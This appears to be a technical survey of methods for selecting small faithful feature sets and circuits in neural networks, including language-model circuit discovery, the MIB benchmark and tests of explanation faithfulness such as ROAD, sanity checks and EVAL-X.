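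A score that combines sufficiency and necessity can underrate a small sufficient set. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that on some tasks, explanations that highlight a minimal subgraph identifying the class have zero faithfulness by this kind of measure. This can happen when features are redundant. Removing one of the dog's two eyes doesn't change the output, so an explanation consisting of that eye has zero necessity, and the harmonic mean of its sufficiency and necessity is also zero.

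## Selecting edges and components inside a language model

A language model's computation also forms a graph, whose nodes are the model's components and whose edges pass one component's output to another. A *circuit* is a small part of this graph that reproduces one behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. Finding a circuit also means maximising G(S) under a size limit, this time with components or edges as the units.

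### Units and contrasting prompts

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has several *attention heads*, which copy information between token positions, and an *MLP block*, which processes each position separately. Each of these components takes its input from a running total, the *residual stream*, and adds its output to it. A component's input is therefore a sum of earlier outputs, and each term in that sum is an edge. Removing a component changes its term in every later component's input, while removing an edge changes the term in only one.

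GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has about 32,000 edges. Finer units include individual neurons in an MLP block and the features of a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a component's activity as a combination of a few features out of many.

The usual baseline is a contrasting prompt. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end with "Mary". If we change the second "John" to "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". We run the model on both prompts and replace each removed unit's value with its value on the contrasting prompt, which is called *activation patching*. G(S) is then the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", averaged over many pairs of prompts.

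A contrasting prompt gives each removed unit a value that it takes on an actual input, which a baseline of zeros may not do. The choice of prompt also determines what the circuit explains. Both prompts above call for a name, so a component that only detects this has the same value on both, and leaving it out of the circuit doesn't change the output. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that changing the replacement value can even reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

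Unlike pixels, units inside a network take input from each other, so a kept component recomputes its output from inputs that may now include contrasting values. If one head detects the repeated name and a later head uses that information, keeping only one of them may achieve nothing, as with the two halves of the street sign.

### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a method from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output:

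1. It takes the next component, starting with the output itself.
2. It gives one of that component's incoming edges its contrasting value and runs the model.
3. It computes the KL divergence between the full model's output and the reduced model's. If this has risen by less than a threshold τ, it removes the edge for good. Otherwise it restores the edge.
4. It tests the component's other incoming edges in the same way, then moves on to the next component.

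This takes one forward pass per candidate edge, so a large model can require an enormous number of passes.

ACDC handles redundancy well because it tests each removal with the earlier ones still in place. Suppose we apply it to the dog example, using the fall in output instead of the KL divergence and a threshold of 1. Removing the first eye doesn't change the output, so ACDC removes it. Removing the second eye would then lower the output by 6, and removing the collar would lower it by 2, so ACDC keeps both, and they form a best pair. Which eye it keeps depends on the order of testing.

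In one experiment, GPT-2 Small had to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. On two tiny transformers that implement known programs, it did poorly when it replaced removed values with contrasting ones, but recovered the exact circuit when it replaced them with zeros. It also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. With logit difference as the objective, it missed the heads that lower the right name's logit, and with KL divergence it found them only at very small thresholds. Small losses can also accumulate, because each test compares the circuit only with its previous version. A thousand removals that each raise the divergence by just under τ could raise it by almost 1,000τ.

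### Edge attribution patching: one gradient for all edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of every edge at once. If e is an edge's value on the original prompt and e′ its value on the contrasting one, the estimated effect of removing the edge is

(e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e,

where L is the output being explained and the gradient comes from the original prompt. The method, edge attribution patching (EAP), keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. It takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass.

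This is gradient times input with a contrasting prompt as the baseline, so it again gives each of the dog's two redundant eyes a score of 0. EAP also can't use ACDC's KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero for the full model. The full model is therefore at a minimum, where every gradient is zero.

The estimates can be poor even without redundancy. On a task of completing a Python function's documentation, EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were too large by about a factor of two. When Syed and colleagues moved the outlying edges they examined towards their contrasting values, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

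EAP nevertheless matched manually found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. This is limited evidence, because those circuits may contain errors. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which improved the result on the documentation task. However, ACDC can't restore anything that EAP discarded. If the first step kept only the top unit in the dog example, it would keep the collar and lose both eyes.

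### EAP-IG: averaging the gradient

EAP-IG replaces the single gradient with an average over m points between the contrasting prompt and the original. There are two versions:

- **EAP-IG-inputs** blends the two prompts' token embeddings and lets the rest of the network respond. It takes about m passes, and Mueller and colleagues use m = 5.
- **EAP-IG-activations** blends the values inside the network one layer at a time, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers. With five steps and 32 layers, that is 160.

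The first version only approximates IG for an internal component. It multiplies the average gradient by the component's total change, but the component's value may follow a curve as the input moves in a straight line. An exact version, called *conductance*, multiplies each step's gradient by the component's change in that step. Arora and colleagues, who introduced Matryoshka Attribution, found that the two versions agree closely in practice.

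Averaging helps when an edge's effect levels off, but redundant edges can still take up many of the top ranks, as redundant pixels do with ordinary IG.

### RelP: changing the backward pass

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged. It changes the gradient calculation by treating the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step and part of the activation function as constants. Where the network multiplies two signals, RelP also halves the gradient to each.

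The street sign example shows why the halving rule is needed. For the term 10·w1·w2, gradient times input gives each half of the sign a score of 10, so the scores total 20 although the output is 10. The halving rule gives each half a score of 5, so the scores add up to the output.

In the dog example, the same rule gives each eye a score of 3 if the network computes 6(w1 + w2 − w1·w2). If the network computes the same function as 6(1 − (1 − w1)(1 − w2)), each eye gets 0. RelP's scores therefore depend on how the network computes the function, which violates implementation invariance. RelP also treats attention weights as constants, so it gives components no credit for influencing where a head attends.

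### Edge Pruning and Node Pruning: learning a mask

Edge Pruning, which Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues published in 2024, gives each edge a hard concrete gate and trains all the gates together. The user chooses t, the share of edges to remove. If s is the share that the gates currently remove on average, the loss includes the term

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

The method also adjusts the two weights during training, making the penalty stronger while s is far from t. Arora and colleagues adapted this method to whole components and called their version Node Pruning.

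A learned mask can account for interactions, because training computes each gate's gradient while the other gates are partly open or closed. But each subset size needs its own training run, as with fixed-area masks on photographs. The gates, the penalty and its schedule also need tuning, and training can be unstable.

| Method | Computation | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One forward pass per candidate edge | Result varies with the threshold and baseline |
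| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Redundant edges score near zero |
| EAP-IG-inputs | About m forward and m backward passes | Redundant edges score alike |
| RelP | One backward pass | Scores depend on how the network is built |
| Edge Pruning | Thousands of training steps for each size | Needs much tuning and a new run for each size |

### How Matryoshka Attribution works

Matryoshka Attribution learns one ranking that is meant to work at every size. It gives each of the N units a score, initially 0, and repeats these steps:

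1. **Budget.** It draws a random size k between 1 and N − 1, and a pair of prompts.
2. **Mask.** It adds the same constant c to every score and applies the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It chooses c so that the results add up to k. These are the mask entries.
3. **Run.** It runs the model with every unit blended. A unit with mask value w outputs w times the value it computes from its current inputs, plus 1 − w times its contrasting value.
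4. **Loss.** It computes a loss, such as minus the logit difference between the right answer and the contrasting one.
5. **Update.** It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores and adjusts them to lower the loss.

There is always exactly one suitable c, because the sum of the mask entries rises steadily with it. A simple search finds it by repeatedly halving an interval. Suppose three units have scores of 2, 0 and −1:

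| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 0 | −1 | |
| Mask at k = 1 (c = −1.24) | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Mask at k = 2 (c = 0.64) | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 2 |

Raising k raises every mask entry, so it never removes a unit to make room for another. After training, the user keeps the k units with the highest scores and fully removes the rest, so each set contains all the smaller ones. The method needs no penalty on size because the mask entries always add up to k.

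Now let units 1 and 2 be the dog's eyes and unit 3 the collar. At k = 2, the slopes of g at this mask are 2.07, 0.40 and 2.00. The second eye has a small slope because the first eye is almost fully present. Each score changes in proportion to

w(1 − w) × (the unit's slope − a weighted average of all the slopes).

The average weighted by w(1 − w) is 1.33. With a step size of 1, the scores change by +0.05, −0.21 and +0.16. This brings the collar's score closer to the second eye's, and further updates eventually raise it higher. The ranking is then first eye, collar, second eye, which is the best possible at both k = 1 and k = 2.

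The factor w(1 − w) is largest when w is 0.5, so updates concentrate on units near the boundary between kept and removed. Two exactly interchangeable units would have equal slopes and keep the same w, but in a real network a tiny difference is enough to separate them.

When the best pair doesn't contain the best single unit, nested sets can't include both. In the film review, sentence a is worth 4.5 alone and 5.5 with b, while b is worth 3 alone and 6 with c. If the method draws both sizes equally often, ranking a then b averages 5 and ranking b then c averages 4.5, so the method misses the best pair. Ranking b and c first would give the higher average only if more than three quarters of the draws had k = 2. A user who needs just one size may do better with a mask trained for that size.

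### How it relates to gradient times input and IG

Arora and colleagues prove two results about the start of training. The first is that the gradient for a unit's score is a centred form of gradient times input, computed with the current mask applied. Centring subtracts the average, as in the update above, and is necessary because adding the same amount to every score would leave the mask unchanged.

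The second result concerns the expected effect of one step of plain gradient descent. When all the scores are 0, every mask entry equals k/N. Call this fraction t. A random k then selects a random point (t, t, …, t) on the straight path that IG uses. The step multiplies the slope at that point by t(1 − t), so its expected value is the average of t(1 − t) times the slope along the path. After centring and rescaling, this equals IG with a weight of

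6t(1 − t)

at each point. Ordinary IG weights all points equally. The new weight is 1.5 in the middle and 0 at both ends, and it averages 1. The result is approximate, with an error that shrinks as the number of units grows.

In the dog example, the weighted averages are again 3, 3 and 2, so the first step raises the mask entries for both eyes and lowers the collar's. Only later steps, once the mask entries are unequal, can account for one eye making the other unnecessary. In tests on whole components, a version without this learning scored 1.33 on the benchmark described below, about the same as IG's 1.30, while the full method scored 2.06.

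Drawing the budget k from a log-uniform distribution, so that small budgets are drawn more often, changes the weight to 2(1 − t) and emphasises points where most of each unit is replaced.

The choice of optimiser also matters. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. With Adam's usual settings, the first step keeps only the sign of each centred slope, so the method loses its connection to IG. This did little harm when the units were whole components, but when they were neurons, the method was worse than IG at finding small circuits. Increasing a constant that Adam adds to the divisor restored information about the size of each slope and largely fixed the problem.

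### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods on the same prompts. Its tasks are choosing a name (as in the sentence about Mary and John), adding and subtracting, and answering questions about school science and the colours of objects. It uses four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in 12 combinations of task and model.

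The benchmark measures a circuit's *faithfulness* as

f(S) = (G(S) − G(∅)) / (G(U) − G(∅)),

where U contains all the units. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than replacing everything, and 1 means that it prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. The benchmark computes f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and takes the area under the curve. It calls this area the *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR), and higher is better.

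A second score, the *circuit-model distance* (CMD), is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. CPR suits a search for components that help the model give the right answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CMD for explaining the model's full algorithm, including any undesirable behaviour. But *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method can get a worse CMD for finding components that oppose the answer. Such components have large absolute scores, so they can enter the circuit early and reduce its faithfulness to below 1.

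To compare units of different kinds, the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing edges. This puts circuits made of whole components at a disadvantage, because they can't be as small as circuits made of single edges. Keeping whole components can also hide a poor choice of edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they ran every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, instead of only the selected edges.

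In the original 2025 comparison, EAP-IG-inputs had the best average on both scores. Measuring each edge's effect exactly, by removing it alone, sometimes gave much worse results. On the name task with the Qwen model, the exact method had a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.72 for a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for the exact method, which is slow, and that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict well the effect of removing many together.

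### Why 5.6 against 1.95 is less decisive than it looks

On the benchmark's public leaderboard in September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution on edges had an average CPR of 5.6, and the runner-up had 1.95. The scores came from a secret test set, so the method could not have been tuned to those prompts.

The lead is real, but CPR has two properties that make it a poor measure of small circuits. First, a logit difference has no upper limit, so removing components that reduce it can push f far above 1. An average of 5.6 means that many of the circuits produce a much larger logit difference in favor of the right answer than the full model does. Such circuits are useful for finding components that support an answer, but they don't match the full model's output.

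Second, CPR gives large circuits most of the weight. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges contribute half of the area, while those with up to 1% contribute less than a hundredth. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because f rises from roughly 0 to 1 between 50% and 100% of the edges.

CPR and CMD can order two rankings differently. Suppose

 the first has f = 1 at every size, so 0.1% of the edges reproduce the model's preference exactly, and its CPR is about 1. The second has f = 0 up to 20% of the edges, f = 3 at 50% and f = 1 at the end. Its CPR is 1.45, so it scores higher even though none of the small circuits it selects works. CMD reverses the order, with values of 0 for the first and about 1.15 for the second.

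Matryoshka Attribution is also well suited to CPR because, in these tests, it maximised the logit difference over sizes drawn uniformly, which is almost exactly what CPR averages. As with Greedy PIG on photographs, a high score partly reflects the similarity between the method's objective and the metric.

Arora and colleagues therefore introduced a second measure, *compactness*. For each circuit size, they compute the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the contrasting one. They then average these shares over a logarithmic scale of size, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. Widening the logit gap on prompts that the circuit already gets right doesn't raise its compactness.

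The component and edge results in the table are averages over the 12 validation pairs, and the neuron results are averages over eight grammar and arithmetic tasks on Llama.

| Units | IG: CPR | IG: compactness | Matryoshka: CPR | Matryoshka: compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 1.30 | 0.47 | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| Edges | 1.56 | 0.93 | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| MLP neurons | 1.47 | 0.60 | 6.22 | 0.56 |

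Matryoshka Attribution has a much higher CPR than IG in every row, but IG has better compactness on edges and neurons. Drawing small budgets more often raises Matryoshka's compactness to 0.92 on edges and 0.62 on neurons, which roughly matches IG, and its CPR is still 6.29 on edges and 3.90 on neurons. IG remains competitive for finding a very small circuit that gives the right answer.

Among the methods that learn masks, Edge Pruning had a CPR of 2.53 on edges and a compactness of only 0.56. Node Pruning improved when separate masks were trained for many sizes, but this took about 50 times as much computation as Matryoshka Attribution, and its CPR was still 0.21 lower on average. Although these masks were trained separately, on average 90% of the units in a smaller Node Pruning set also appeared in a larger one, so requiring nested sets probably does little harm to the results on these tasks.

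### How the gradient methods compare

The number of steps in IG matters more than its formula. On whole components, five steps gave an average CPR of 0.82, ten gave 1.30 and thirty gave 1.29. Going from five steps to ten helped some models more than others. On the name task, it raised Qwen's CPR from 0.25, the level of a random ranking, to 1.37, but GPT-2's only from 1.29 to 1.54. Computing one gradient per pair of prompts, at a random point on the path, gave a CPR of 1.31, so spreading the computation over more prompts can work as well as taking many steps on each.

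RelP averaged only 0.72 in the same test. This conflicts with an earlier paper with the same lead author, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which reports that RelP was the best attribution method on the benchmark. RelP may have scored low here because it treats attention weights as constants. AttnLRP, a related method that passes some credit through them, averaged 1.32.

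The test also shows how strongly components depend on each other. Arora and colleagues measured each component's exact effect in two ways. Ranking components by the effect of removing each one from an otherwise intact model gave an average CPR of 1.15. Ranking them by the effect of restoring each one while all the others kept their contrasting values gave 0.28, barely better than random. A component restored alone rarely has any effect without the later components that use its output.

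### Circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Many researchers have assumed that single neurons are poor units for circuits because a network spreads each concept over many of them. Sparse autoencoders are one response, but they must be trained separately and reproduce the original activity only approximately.

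The result depends on which values are treated as neurons. An MLP block computes many hidden values, applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, and then mixes them to produce its output. Earlier comparisons treated the output values as neurons. Using the hidden values before the mixing step instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The proposed explanation is that applying a function to each hidden value separately makes the network more likely to store meaningful information in individual values, while the mixing step has no such effect.

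The main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". The researchers chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns and tested them on 40 others. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two units, and replaced each removed unit with its average value over the dataset.

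About 200 neurons chosen by their RelP scores almost fully reproduced the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them almost eliminated it, so the set was nearly sufficient and nearly necessary. RelP found smaller circuits of neurons than IG did, and it used one backward pass per example instead of ten. With IG, neurons were still somewhat less efficient than sparse autoencoder features, so matching them required both the right units and a suitable attribution method.

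200 neurons may not be enough for more open-ended behaviour, because choosing between two verb forms is a simple decision and the sentences follow fixed patterns. In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, which requires several steps. Small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changing their activity changed the model's answer. This is stronger evidence of their role than a high faithfulness score alone, because it tests a specific prediction about what the neurons do.

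## Measuring whether the selected set is faithful

A selected set is *faithful* if it reflects what the network used to compute its output. There is no known correct set to compare it with. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) point out in *TIMING* that even artificial data built around a known pattern doesn't provide one, because the network may have learned to rely on something else. Researchers therefore combine several partial tests. A sensible order is to keep only the selected features in the input, remove only those features, repeat both tests with sets of other sizes, compare the results with those for random sets, and finally randomise the network's weights.

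### Keeping the set and removing it

The first two tests take one network run each. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) measures both by how far the predicted class's probability falls. *Sufficiency* is the fall when only the set is kept, so lower is better. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall when only the set is removed, so higher is better. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 on the full photograph, 0.80 with only the set and 0.30 without it, sufficiency is 0.10 and comprehensiveness is 0.60. Sufficiency is negative if the set gives the class a higher probability than the full input.

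Together, the two tests distinguish four cases. The examples use the dog, whose full output is 8, and the street sign with the lamp post, whose full output is 13.

| Only the set kept | Set removed | Example | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Both eyes (6 and 2) | The set holds most of the evidence |
| High | High | One eye (6 and 8) | The set is enough, but other units can replace it |
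| Low | Low | Half of the sign (0 and 3) | The set matters, but only together with other units |
| Low | High | The collar (2 and 6) | The set has a small effect |

Readers also need the output with every unit at baseline to judge either result.

Insertion and deletion curves repeat these tests at every size. They show whether a good result depends on the choice of k, but the area under a curve can hide the result at the size the user cares about. Suppose one ranking gives outputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 with 5%, 10% and 20% of the units kept, and another gives 0.1, 0.7 and 1.0. Both average 0.6, but only the first is useful to someone who wants a 5% set. Curves also require a complete ranking, and a method that returns one set has no meaningful order for the remaining units. A long SEAMS run has nearly the same problem.

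### Comparing with random sets

An output of 0.80 is weak evidence that the selected set is faithful if most sets of that size do as well. In the next test, we therefore draw many random sets of the same size and count how many match the selected one. If none of 1,000 does, we can be fairly confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all sets of that size would.

The random sets need to match the selected set in shape as well as size. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half the pixels from photographs of birds and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random but only 28% when they formed one random rectangle, though neither choice used any information about a network. Deleting compact regions chosen by a method will therefore lower accuracy more than deleting scattered pixels, even if the method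 chooses the wrong regions, so the fair comparison is with random regions.

Comparing the selected set with a typical random set is also a lenient test when the method tried hundreds of candidates before choosing one. Comparing it with the best of several hundred random sets would be fairer.

### Randomising the network's weights

An explanation of a network should change when the network changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, tests this by replacing the trained weights with random ones, running the attribution method again and comparing the two results. One version randomises layers cumulatively, starting with those nearest the output, and another randomises a single layer at a time. A related test trains a second network on shuffled labels and compares the attributions of the two networks.

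Overlap is the natural way to compare selected sets. Two unrelated sets, each containing 10% of the pixels, share about 10% of their members by chance, so an overlap of 80% after randomisation would suggest that the method responds mostly to the photograph. For example, it may be picking out edges, which look like a sensible explanation because they trace the object.

Several popular methods did badly on this test. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods in the original study fully passed, and for some of the others, maps that looked very similar differed on the numerical measures. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites guided backpropagation as a method whose results did not depend on the weights. This method uses a modified gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

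Later work made that conclusion less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data and the task. Its modified tests use images of several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed these tests. It highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for one with random weights. Photographs with a single central object may leave a method little else to highlight.

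A feature ranking can also correctly stay the same when the weights change. For example, a linear function might have two inputs with values 10 and 1 and a baseline of zero. With weights of 3 and 2, IG scores the inputs 30 and 2. With weights of 1 and 4, it scores them 10 and 4. The first input ranks first both times because it contributes more to the output with either set of weights.

Passing the randomisation test proves even less than failing it. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass easily, because it would give a completely different set for every network. The test therefore can't identify the right set, but it can expose a method that ignores the network, and researchers still use it for that. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, reports the correlation between maps before and after randomising each layer.

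### Retraining, and how ROAD fills in removed pixels

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address the problem of unfamiliar inputs. It computes attributions for every training and test image, removes the top-ranked pixels from all of them, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method.

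However, a retrained network can learn from the shape of the removed region. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good method removes the object but leaves a grey patch on the same side. The retrained network can use the patch to find the answer, so accuracy stays high and the method scores badly. The researchers tested this effect by training a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values, using a dataset of small photographs. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the complete photographs.

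Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the hole hard to see:

1. It sets each removed pixel equal to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, so the weights sum to 1.
2. Where neighbouring pixels are both missing, it solves their equations together. If the known neighbours contribute 0.5 to one missing pixel and 0.2 to the one beside it, the equations are a = 0.5 + b/6 and b = 0.2 + a/6, which give a = 0.55 and b = 0.29.
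3. It adds a little random noise, so that a network can't recognise filled-in pixels by their exact averages.

When removed pixels were filled with a constant value, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave rankings of eight attribution methods with a correlation of −0.01. With the ROAD fill, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also made little difference to the rankings with the ROAD fill. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining was 0.84 in one removal order and 0.94 in the other, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for the constant fill. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

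Redundant units can make the two orders differ for a valid reason, so greater agreement between them is not always a good sign. Interpolation can also restore what the test was meant to remove, as it did for scattered pixels in the SEAMS control experiment.

### Why retraining answers a different question

ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the altered data, which can differ from the information the original network used. Suppose the label is the first of two coin flips, and a badly trained network uses only the second. A correct explanation of this network selects the second flip. When ROAR removes that flip, a new network learns to use the first and is always right, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible score. Another method might select the first flip regardless of what the original network does. This method gets the best possible score, because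 a new network trained without the first flip can do no better than chance.

Song and colleagues use an example like this to prove that altering an attribution map can improve its ROAR score while destroying all the information it held about the network. They then altered real maps by either blurring them or replacing each value with the highest one nearby. Neither alteration uses the network, so neither can add information about it. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78, while taking the highest nearby value improved them in 74 and 76. Smooth, compact masks seem to score better on both tests, which gives region methods an advantage over those that rank single pixels.

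Retraining is the right test when the aim is to choose inputs for a new model, as in the experiment that used Greedy PIG to choose columns of advertising data.

Hase and colleagues instead train the network on masked inputs from the start. Each training batch also includes a copy of every text with most of its tokens hidden at random. The network has therefore seen masked inputs before it is tested on them, and the tests apply to the same network that makes the predictions. This training lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average, but it had a large effect on the explanations. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, an ordinary network was slightly more confident when given the best sets from a random search than when given the full text. For a network trained on masked inputs, confidence was 15 points lower with the best sets than with the full text.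 Much of the apparent sufficiency on the ordinary network seems to have come from its erratic response to masked text.

The drawback is that the explanation applies only to networks trained this way. Someone who has to explain a network already in use can't choose how it was trained.

### When contributions cancel

Suppose an output of 3 is the sum of four contributions: +5, −4, +1 and +1. Two pairs could count as the most important units.

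| Pair removed | Output afterwards | Change from removing both together | Changes added up step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 and −4 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| +1 and +1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Removing the two largest contributions together changes the output by 1, while removing the two smallest changes it by 2. A test that removes both at once scores the smallest pair higher, but a test that removes them one at a time and adds up the changes after each removal scores the largest pair higher. If the test instead keeps a pair, +5 and +1 give the highest output, 6, while +1 and +1 give 2, the closest to the original 3.

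Jang and colleagues found that this affects published comparisons of methods for time series. They introduced a score called *cumulative prediction difference*, calculated by removing the top-ranked points one at a time and adding up how far the class probabilities move at each step. They applied it to a network that predicts deaths in hospital from MIMIC-III, a collection of patient records. The table compares this score with the usual test, the share of predictions that stay the same when the top 10% of points are removed.

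| Method | Predictions unchanged (lower is better) | Cumulative difference, 50 points (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Extrmask, which learns a mask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| IG, ranked by absolute score | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| IG, ranked by signed score | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |

Extrmask beats unsigned IG on the usual test but clearly loses to it on the cumulative one. The third row shows the effect of sign on the usual test, where ranking the same IG scores from most positive to most negative, instead of by size, moves IG from behind Extrmask to well ahead of it. TIMING, the paper's own method, is a version of IG that holds random stretches of the time series at their original values while computing gradients. On the usual test alone, it would look like one of the worst methods in the table.

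Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a method can inflate the cumulative score by alternating between positive and negative points. Suppose four points contribute +2, +2, −2 and −2 to a logit, so that the probability starts at 0.5. Removing the two positive points first and then the negative ones moves the probability to 0.12, 0.02, 0.12 and back to 0.5, a total movement of 0.96. Alternating the signs moves it to 0.12, 0.5, 0.12 and 0.5, a total of 1.52. Jang and colleagues say that methods should not use the signs to order the points.

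The cumulative score is also a poor measure for choosing a small set, because it rewards finding every influential point, including those that work against the prediction. A sufficient set only has to produce the right output. In the same study, with 20% of the points masked, Extrmask did better than IG on both comprehensiveness (0.234 compared with 0.001) and sufficiency (−0.084 compared with 0.004). So Extrmask is the better choice for finding a set that supports the prediction, and IG for finding every point that influences it. The circuit benchmark's two scores can disagree for a similar reason.

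### Selectors that signal the answer

Some methods train a second network, a *selector*, to choose the units for any input in a single pass. PGExplainer does this for graph edges. L2X and INVASE also train a *predictor*, which predicts the label from the selected units alone. Because the selector and predictor learn together, the selector can learn to encode the label in its choice of units.

Suppose a selector may keep one word of each film review. It reads the whole review, then keeps the first word if the review is positive and the second if it is negative. From "The acting was superb" it keeps "The", and from "The acting was dreadful" it keeps "acting". The predictor learns that a kept first word means "positive". Its accuracy is perfect, although neither word describes the film.

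In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), L2X kept a single pixel of each handwritten digit image, and its predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits, so the information must have been in the pixel's position.

EVAL-X trains a separate predictor on inputs in which each unit has an even chance of being hidden. Because this predictor isn't trained on the selector's choices, it can't learn a code in which the choice of units signals the label. Given the pixels that L2X had selected, it was right only 11.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. ROAR-style retraining would not work as a check, because the new network could also learn the code.

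The researchers also used this kind of predictor to train a new selector, REAL-X. Its accuracy on the digits was 93.8%, and still 86.7% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists compared four methods on chest X-rays and ranked REAL-X's selections first almost every time.

EVAL-X can miss a subtler kind of signalling. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example with three coin flips, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label matches a 90% of the time, and if c is 0, it matches b 90% of the time. A selector that may keep only one value uses c to choose, keeping a if c is 1 and b if c is 0. The value it keeps is relevant, but the explanation leaves out c, which determined the choice.

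Puli and colleagues call signalling *encoding*. A selection is encoding if, when we already know the values of the kept units, learning that the selector chose those units gives us more information about the label. In the example, a alone predicts the label with 70% accuracy. If we also know that the selector chose a, we can infer that c is 1, and the accuracy rises to 90%.

Their test, STRIPE-X, starts from the EVAL-X score, which is the average log-likelihood of the label given only the kept values. It then subtracts a penalty of 20 times the extra information in the choice. For the three coins, the scores work out as follows (higher is better):

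| Units kept | EVAL-X | Penalty | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a or b it points to | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| a if c is 1, otherwise b | −0.44 | 2.03 | −2.48 |

EVAL-X gives its best score to the honest two-unit explanation, but with a limit of one unit it ranks the selector that hides c first. STRIPE-X ranks that selector last with a penalty multiplier of 20, but with a multiplier of 1 the selector would score −0.54 and still rank above the honest one-unit choices. Both tests also rely on models to estimate the probabilities, and a poor estimate can cause a false alarm or a missed case.

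STRIPE-X detected signalling in the selections made by REAL-X, a method designed to prevent it. When REAL-X had to keep one of four image patches, it always chose the relevant animal picture and left out the colour patch that determined which picture was relevant. Llama 3, a language model, did much the same. Puli and colleagues gave it short reviews containing one adjective for the writer's day and one for a film, followed by a sentence that sometimes swapped what the adjectives described. They asked it for every word that had influenced its choice. In over 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

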